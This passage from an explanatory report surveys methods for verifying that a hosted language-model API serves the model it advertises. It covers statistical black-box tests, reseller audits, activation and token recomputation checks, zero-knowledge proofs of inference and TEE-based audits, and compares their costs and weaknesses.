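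   z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Hₜ is the average surprise at that position and σₜ² is its variance. They then find the single temperature setting that brings the whole batch's z-scores closest to zero overall, and count the answers that still have z above 3 at that setting.

If an answer's total surprise is 51, the expected total is 38 and the standard deviation is 4, then z is 3.25 and the answer counts as unusual.

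The fourth step distinguishes legitimate changes in settings from answers by another model. A higher temperature or a repetition penalty makes all of the host's answers somewhat more or less surprising. Adjusting the temperature removes much of this shift, but occasional answers from another model still stand out. To set the threshold, the tester simulates 16–19 legitimate configurations locally and uses the highest count that any of them would plausibly produce. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, this was 7 out of 200.

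On 26 honest commercial endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The researchers ran these trials by mixing real answers from the substitutes with locally generated answers from the claimed model. All three weaker results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In one of them, which used long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate stayed at or below 7% even when the substitute supplied a quarter of 400 answers. A provider may gain little by serving an older model of the same size, but a customer who needs the new release's improvements would not get them.

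The test's accuracy depends heavily on which configurations it treats as legitimate. When the researchers left out configurations with repetition penalties, the test falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of short-answer audits.

### Random choices as fingerprints

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each favours different answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a test called distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA). The tester asks five simple questions 50 times each, such as a request to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, then compares how often each answer appears with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers per question from the trusted source.

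For each question, a chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if both services had the same habits:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose the trusted source chose blue 700 times and red 300 times, and the suspect service chose blue 20 times and red 30 times. The statistic is about 20, a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. A second formula combines the five probabilities p₁ to p₅:

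T = ⅕ Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)),  combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent becomes very large as pⱼ approaches zero, so one revealing question can decide the result. DFA treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If the colour question has that value and the other four have the uninformative value of 0.5, the combined probability is 0.0005.

DFA clearly separated nearly all of the 240 pairings of 16 models. For four models that Miao and colleagues examined more closely, over 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But these habits also depend on the settings, so DFA often flagged the service when the researchers changed only the system prompt, output format or sampling settings. It rejected DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time when the model was asked to answer in a certain style or format.

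Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for short random strings instead, such as eight random digits. Their system, IRIS, turns each string into 179 measurements of its patterns, and a classifier estimates how likely the claimed model was to produce it. A string that looks untypical of that model is called a tell. If an honest service produces tells at rate a, a known substitute at rate q and the suspect service at rate f, the substitute's share of the traffic is roughly

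ê = (f − a) / (q − a).

With a = 5%, q = 65% and f = 23%, the estimate is 0.18 / 0.60, or 30%.

The tests have different requirements and weaknesses.

| Test | Trusted source needed | Size of a typical audit | Main weakness found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Official API or the weights | 250 answers | Flags honest changes of settings |
| Rank-based test | The weights | One answer per prompt | No power at 10% substitution in *API-TAIL*'s comparison |
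| KBF | Official API | 105–681 questions, ten per request | Quantized copies pass |
| API-TAIL | The weights | 200 answers | Often misses the model's previous release |
| DFA | Official API | 250 answers | Flags honest changes of settings |
| IRIS | Official API | 80 answers | Can flag an honest host |

Most comparisons of these methods come from the developers of one of them, and the results conflict. Zhang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.7% for IRIS, but Fang and colleagues got four false alarms in 16 checks with it. *API-TAIL* adapted the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing to its own broad definition of an honest service, which neither test was designed for, and found that both had zero power. No neutral group has yet compared all of these methods.

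### When only some answers come from the cheaper model

A provider can make detection harder by diluting, which means serving the substitute on only a fraction e of requests. In n independent requests, the chance of getting at least one answer from the substitute is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a provider answers a random fraction e of requests with a cheaper substitute model, the probability that a customer receives at least one substitute answer in n requests is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.1 and n = 20, this is 0.88. The customer will therefore probably receive a substitute's answer quite soon, but may not recognise it. If a test recognises a proportion q of these answers, e becomes eq in the formula, and the customer needs about 3/(eq) requests for a 95% chance of recognising at least one. With e = 0.1 and q = 0.5, that is 60 requests. Halving e doubles the number.

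This calculation assumes that the claimed model almost never produces an answer that looks like the substitute's. The overall false-alarm rate over 60 requests stays at 5% only if no more than about one in 1,200 of the claimed model's answers looks like the substitute's. Many pairs of models are too similar to meet this limit, and in those cases the customer can only compare averages over the whole batch.

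Averages need far more samples. The suspect service's distribution is

Q = (1 − e)P + eR,

where R is the substitute's distribution. Take any measurable feature of an answer whose average differs by Δ between the two models. In the mixture the average moves by only eΔ. Random variation in the average of n answers is about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation for one answer. The shift stands out only if eΔ is several times larger than σ/√n, so n has to grow as

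n ∝ σ² / (e²Δ²).

If Δ equals σ, a simple test with 5% false alarms and 95% power needs about 11 answers to detect full substitution but about 1,080 to detect substitution in 10% of answers. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks with the square of the substituted share, and the value of 6 in the earlier example would fall to 0.06 at a 10% share.

The results from 2026 lie between these two cases. For typical pairs of commercial models, Zhang and colleagues needed about 8 strings to detect a 40% share, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%, close to the favourable rule. These figures come from a diagnostic of how well the evidence separates honest from diluted services. Their full audit uses a fixed threshold and follows the less favourable rule. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% share with an average power of 85%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, mostly closely related models,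 that the strings could not reliably separate. KBF's perfect record applies only to full substitution. For eight pairs of models, one round of questions reached 95% power only if the substitute supplied at least 22–75% of the answers, depending on the pair. A second round lowered the required share to 15–55%.

A provider who substitutes 1% of requests could escape all of these tests at their usual size, but would save very little. Non-random substitution is a more serious problem. A reseller might use the cheaper model only at busy hours or for certain accounts, and an audit on a quiet Sunday from a new account would miss it.

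### Audits of resellers

Fang and colleagues used KBF to test 42 endpoints on 11 anonymous reseller platforms and flagged 12. They give detailed results for six of the platforms, where they flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Two of those seven were close to the threshold, but others were not, including one sold as Claude Opus 4.6 that disagreed with the reference on 47.9% of the questions.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the sample, accounted for 10 of the 12 flags. The researchers never flagged GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Seven platforms sold both Claude models at a low and a higher price. Five of the seven low-priced Opus endpoints failed, compared with one of the seven higher-priced ones. Resellers replacing expensive models to save money would produce this pattern, though cheap endpoints might also have more hidden prompts or other changes.

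Zhang and colleagues cite two other surveys that found similar problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that about 45.8% of shadow endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and a study of API gateways recorded silent downgrades and incorrect bills. The surveys' failure rates aren't comparable, because each chose its own sellers and test, but they show that the problem is common enough to make checking worth a dollar to a buyer of discounted access.

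### What a provider can still get away with

The 2026 tests resolve several of the objections from 2025. They can tolerate many legitimate differences between hosts, detect some partial substitution, and cost little enough to repeat every week. A reseller who replaces an expensive model with a much cheaper one on every request now has a high risk of being caught. Cai and colleagues' conclusion still holds for a provider who tries to avoid detection, and for substitutes very close to the original.

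The biggest remaining weakness is that a provider who recognises a test query can send it to the real model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that perfect recognition would defeat KBF. DFA's five questions, repeated 50 times each, are easy to spot, and so are requests for random digits. KBF's questions are harder to filter because every tester can generate new ones. Fang and colleagues also had a cheap model reword them as everyday questions and sent them one at a time, which caught all ten substitutions they tried. Still, a customer who suddenly asks for hundreds of boiling points and chromosome counts may attract attention.

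Tests that use ordinary prompts are harder for a provider to recognise, which favours API-TAIL and the rank-based test. A customer with the model's weights could even apply API-TAIL's scoring to answers already received in normal use, so the provider would have no test to recognise. The customer would first have to calibrate the threshold for their own kind of prompts.

A provider could also train the cheaper model to pass detection tests. Zhang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, which demonstrates fine-tuning a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

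Tests can also miss quantized versions that stay close to the original model. KBF flagged none of nine quantized hosts, some of them using only 4 bits, and API-TAIL passed 4-bit hosts when the answers were short. Both tests tolerate quantization partly by design, because some honest hosts use it. IRIS is stricter. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same open model, so it would also flag many hosts that nobody would accuse of fraud. Fang and colleagues' test, which compares answers question by question, falls between these in strictness. It distinguished three of five GLM-4.7 hosts from the original, and one DeepSeek host that advertised 8-bit weights. Customers have to decide how much quantization they will accept before they can choose a test.

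Tests of closed models also depend on a trusted source of reference answers. Fang and colleagues collected many of theirs from third-party hosts, such as Amazon for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer who buys directly from the developer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. In September 2026, 16.5% of GLM-5's answers differed from those it had given in March, up from 4.2%. Something had clearly changed, but the test could not show whether it was the model.

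Providers willing to cooperate could give customers stronger evidence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a signature in the reasoning summaries that many models display. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own list of favoured words, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use those words more often. To check a published summary, the auditor counts the favoured words and tests whether the total fits the claimed model.

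At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this system detected between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The four models in the main test were small, with at most 7 billion weights. Rewriting the summaries reduced average detection to 79%, and an imitator trained on published summaries passed up to 63% of the time. The signature covers only the summary, so a provider could use a cheap model to answer the question and the advertised one to write the summary.

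### What a flag proves

A flag shows that a service's answers are inconsistent with those of a particular reference, on particular prompts at a particular time. Miao and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish another model from an added search tool or some other change in the serving stack. A hidden system prompt alone led API-TAIL to flag one host in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. The difference was real, but the host wasn't deceiving anyone, since it had openly documented the prompt.

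False alarms also matter more when customers test many services or repeat a test often. Suppose that 10 of 100 resellers substitute models, and that a test catches 95% of substitutions but wrongly flags 5% of honest services. On average, it will flag 9.5 dishonest resellers and 4.5 honest ones, so about a third of the flags will be wrong. A customer who runs the same test on one honest service every day for a year should expect about 18 false alarms.

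A customer whose test flags a service should repeat it with new questions at another time, and ask the seller about the model's numerical precision, system prompt and sampling settings. If the flag persists and the seller can't explain it, the customer has a good reason to leave, since the service doesn't behave like the one they chose. Answers alone can't support a public accusation of fraud, which needs evidence of what the seller knew and did, such as server records or an admission.

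## Can a provider prove that an answer came from the claimed model without trusted hardware?

Black-box tests compare batches of answers, so they can't show which model wrote one particular reply. A cooperating provider can supply better evidence without trusted hardware. It can save a compact record of each calculation that anyone with the weights can check, or produce a mathematical proof that customers can check without the weights.

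### Comparing activations

Checking an answer takes less work than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but a checker already has the whole answer and can feed it in with the prompt, so the GPU processes all the tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput gain at 3–5 times. Rounding makes the checker's numbers differ slightly from the provider's, so any comparison needs a tolerance.

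The method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token.

1. The provider takes the activations from the model's final hidden layer and picks the 128 largest in each block of 32 tokens.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each made up of a position and a value, and saves the coefficients.
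3. The checker runs the prompt and answer through their own copy of the weights and finds the largest activations.
4. They evaluate the provider's polynomial at those positions. If the results are close enough to their own values, the answer passes.

The polynomial saves space because the provider doesn't have to store the positions. For example, the line through (2, 5) and (4, 9) is y = 2x + 1, so the numbers 2 and 1 are enough to recover the value at each position. A TOPLOC record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. If a model has 4,096 activations per token and each takes two bytes, storing them all would take about 262,000 bytes for the same 32 tokens.

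Ong and colleagues found that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt and precision that they tried, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models misses smaller changes such as quantization.

A more basic weakness of activation checks is that they don't show which model wrote the answer. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the advertised one, and save the genuine activations from that second run. Karvonen and colleagues argue that providers would have no incentive to do this, because they would still have to pay to run the advertised model. That seems too optimistic, since by their own figures processing an existing answer is several times cheaper than generating it.

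### Comparing tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes this gap by also checking the random choice of each token. Many inference engines make this choice by adding random noise to each possible token's score, or logit, and picking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. A seed determines all the noise, so a checker with the same seed and weights can predict the token. If the provider returned a different token, the checker calculates how far that token's total falls below the predicted token's.

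Suppose the checker's total is 5.7 for "red" and 5.3 for "blue", but the provider answered "blue". The score for that token is the gap between the totals, 0.4. If the totals had been 5.70 and 5.69, rounding could easily explain why the provider answered "blue". The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from honest machines.

When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. However, over 95% often still match after a minor change, so the test needs many tokens to tell the two cases apart. Activation-DiFR, a second method, needs far fewer. It multiplies the activations by a random matrix to get a short fingerprint, and the checker measures the distance between the provider's fingerprint and their own.

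The table shows roughly how many tokens each method needed to distinguish altered services from honest ones almost perfectly while flagging at most 1% of honest batches.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 2–4 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier tokens' intermediate results | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Not covered |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Not covered |

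These results depend on how closely the checker's hardware matches the provider's. When the researchers accepted output from several kinds of GPU as honest, Token-DiFR's standard score could no longer reliably detect the temperature change for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it could when the hardware matched.

Token-DiFR adds no data to the answer, but the provider has to tell the checker the seed. The provider shouldn't choose the seed freely, or it could try several and keep the one that best suits a cheaper model. A customer with an open model's weights can avoid needing the seed by requesting greedy decoding. The researchers tested commercial Llama 3.1 8B hosts this way, without the hosts' help.

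### How many answers need checking?

Suppose that a provider substitutes 300 answers in a month, and a checker reruns a random 1% of all its answers. Each substituted answer has a 99% chance of escaping selection, so the chance of checking at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The chance of catching a substitution depends on the number of substituted answers, not on the provider's total traffic. With only ten, the chance falls to about 10%. It also falls if the check sometimes misses substitutes. If it misses half of them, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

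Rerunning 1% of answers at a third to a fifth of their original cost would add only about 0.2–0.3% to the cost of generating them. False alarms add up, as they do in black-box tests, so checkers need to combine evidence from many answers before accusing anyone.

The provider must also save its evidence before it learns which answers the checker will choose. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a provider that serves customers a substitute model but answers the checker's questions with the real one. To counter this, the paper requires the provider to publish the Merkle root of a record of patterns in the model's activations before the checker asks anything.

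### Proofs that don't require the weights

Customers of closed models can't use any of these methods themselves because, as Song points out, they lack the weights, the hidden parts of the prompt and often the seed. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can convince them that an answer came from the claimed model without revealing these.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes the general task as proving that f(x, w) = y without revealing w. For a language model, x is the prompt, w the weights and y the answer. The provider and customer follow these broad steps.

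1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a value such as Hash(w ‖ r), where r is a random number that helps hide the weights. It can't later claim that the value stood for other weights.
2. **Proof.** The provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate results, and proves that they follow from each other and from the committed weights. It derives random test points by hashing its commitments, so it can't choose convenient ones.
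3. **Verification.** The customer checks the proof against the published commitment, the prompt and the answer.

The proof can be much easier to check than the calculation because random tests expose errors. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50),

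with a semicolon between rows. The customer picks a random vector, say (1, 10), and multiplies it by B to get (65, 87), then by A to get (239, 543). Multiplying the same vector by C also gives (239, 543). If the provider had written 20 instead of 19, the last result would have started with 240. For matrices with n rows and columns, this check takes about n² steps, compared with about n³ for the usual way of multiplying them. Modern proof systems use related methods that spare the customer from seeing the matrices.

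Other operations, such as rounding, are harder to prove, so many systems check them against tables of permitted inputs and outputs. Proof systems also calculate with remainders after division by a large prime p, so a number larger than p could be mistaken for a smaller one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) sets limits on every step to prevent this.

### How fast are the proofs?

zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B, after 986 seconds for the commitment. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving. That seems far too high, because a provider can reuse its commitment to the weights and prove a finished answer in one pass.

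In November 2026, two systems generated proofs for much larger models on a single GPU. FlashProve is a prototype from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Sable is from MoonMath.ai.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens proved together | 24 requests of 1,024 | One sequence of 4,096 |
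| Proving time | About 221–226 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Proving time compared with inference | About 72–94 times as long | 41–50 times as long |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB per request | 134.8 MiB |
| Checking time on a CPU | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Weights hidden | Yes | No |

The ratios use different baselines. FlashProve's compares GPU time with vLLM on eight GPUs, while Sable's compares it with Solberg's own engine. FlashProve is also much less efficient for single requests. Its speed falls from about 111 tokens a second to 17 without batching, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

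Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

Proofs on ordinary processors are still slow, even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, nevertheless describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

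### What the proofs cover

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the goal as proving that each response came from the committed model. Solberg, who developed the rival Sable, says FlashProve's default policy checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional policy checks every token of a saved reply against a looser standard. Neither policy checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete. Sable checks every generated token, the stopping rule and the random sampling, which uses a seed based on the customer's nonce.

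Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because floating-point results vary with the machine and the batch. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integer version had the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their 16-bit versions on tests of knowledge and mathematics, a difference many customers would accept.

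*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that the commitment doesn't show that the integer version behaves like the original. Like a published hash of closed weights, the commitment also can't reveal that the provider committed to a poor copy from the start. But with Sable, anyone can detect this for an open model by recomputing the commitment.

Sable's proofs reveal some information about the calculation, so Solberg recommends them only for open models. About 20,000 such proofs could leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but users have to trust its software as well as its mathematics. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove properties of the protocol and to write a reference verifier, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code agree.

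### Proving only part of a calculation

Providers can reduce the computation needed for proofs by committing to the whole calculation and proving only a random part of it. *Seal, Then Sample* does this with models of up to 70 billion weights. Its method commits to the activations at every boundary between sections before selecting which sections to prove.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how much of the model's work it has changed. Suppose a model has 80 layers and the proof covers eight chosen at random. If the provider falsified one layer, the proof has a 10% chance of including it. If the provider skipped the work in 40 layers, the proof has a 99.7% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a provider that skips many layers to save money than one that tampers with only a few.

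*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a 3.4 MB proof took 12.4 milliseconds. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference on Llama-2-7B. But each lightweight proof discloses some of the weights, so the method is unsuitable for a closed model that answers many requests.

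Song's *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project from FlashProve, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. It lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point engine and checks each sampled operation to within a rounding tolerance. The proof also covers hidden prompts, hidden reasoning and token sampling.

If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song's default settings use σ = 0.5 and 105 samples from each of three pools. The provider can retry in private until the samples miss the errors, so Song assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. Even then, the provider's chance of avoiding detection in one pool is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion.

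At σ = 0.5, however, a provider can skip almost half of the calculation or change almost half of the tokens with no guarantee of detection. Reducing the limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song expects the default to be enough for common forms of cheating, since switching models changes almost everything.

The guarantee doesn't cover some larger savings. Song estimates that a provider could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a long prompt by blanking out the prompt's intermediate values above an early layer, and only about 4% of the calculation would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers. Song excludes the attack as "exotic", but the savings would give a provider a strong reason to try it.

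The prototype is also slow. With 153 samples and a weaker guarantee, it took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove that an answer came from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The argument that the faster version reveals nothing secret is still incomplete.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Who needs the weights | Does a close quantized copy pass? | Hidden prompts and sampling | What the provider must change |
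|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Provider and checker | Sometimes | Checker needs the full prompt; sampling not covered | Save activation records |
| Token-DiFR | Provider and checker | 4-bit copies fail after a few hundred tokens | Checker needs the full prompt; sampling covered | Agree on seeds |
| Activation-DiFR | Provider and checker | 4-bit copies fail after a few tokens | Checker needs the full prompt; sampling not covered | Save fingerprints |
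| Sable | Provider | No, unless the provider committed to that copy | Sampling covered; the proof can't keep prompts secret | Serve an integer model |
| FlashProve | Provider | One token may not reveal it | Sampling not covered | Serve an integer model |
| FlashProve-Next | Provider | A fully quantized copy should fail; a partly quantized one may pass | Both covered | Record intermediate values and publish rounding limits |

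TEE attestation takes far less computation than proving every answer. *OpenPcc* added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's work on each request, on top of the overhead of the protected hardware. TEEs can also keep prompts from the machine's operator, which neither recomputation nor a proof of inference does. But customers have to trust the hardware, which a proof doesn't require. Song adds that attestation ties providers to certain GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

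Providers could also prove only the answers that customers challenge. Proving a random 1% of answers with FlashProve would add about 72–94% to the GPU time of ordinary inference, whereas proving every answer would add 72–94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. The provider would have to sign every answer before any challenge, so that it couldn't replace a challenged answer with one from the right model.

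### Letting an auditor recompute in private

A closed developer could use recomputation at much lower cost by letting an outside auditor do the checking. The arrangement might work as follows.

1. The developer commits to its weights, gives customers a signed record of each answer, and publishes a Merkle root of all the records every day.
2. After publication, a public random number selects 1% of the answers.
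3. The auditor reruns them on the committed weights, with the hidden prompts and seeds, on a machine that the developer can't secretly alter.
4. The auditor publishes the number of checks and failures.

Customers would need to compare some of their signed records with the published root to rule out a split view. The auditor would also see private prompts unless the rerun took place inside a TEE. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* cites AFTUNE, which runs such spot checks in a TEE with 14–83% overhead. The developer could then serve customers on its usual hardware and use TEEs only for the audit.
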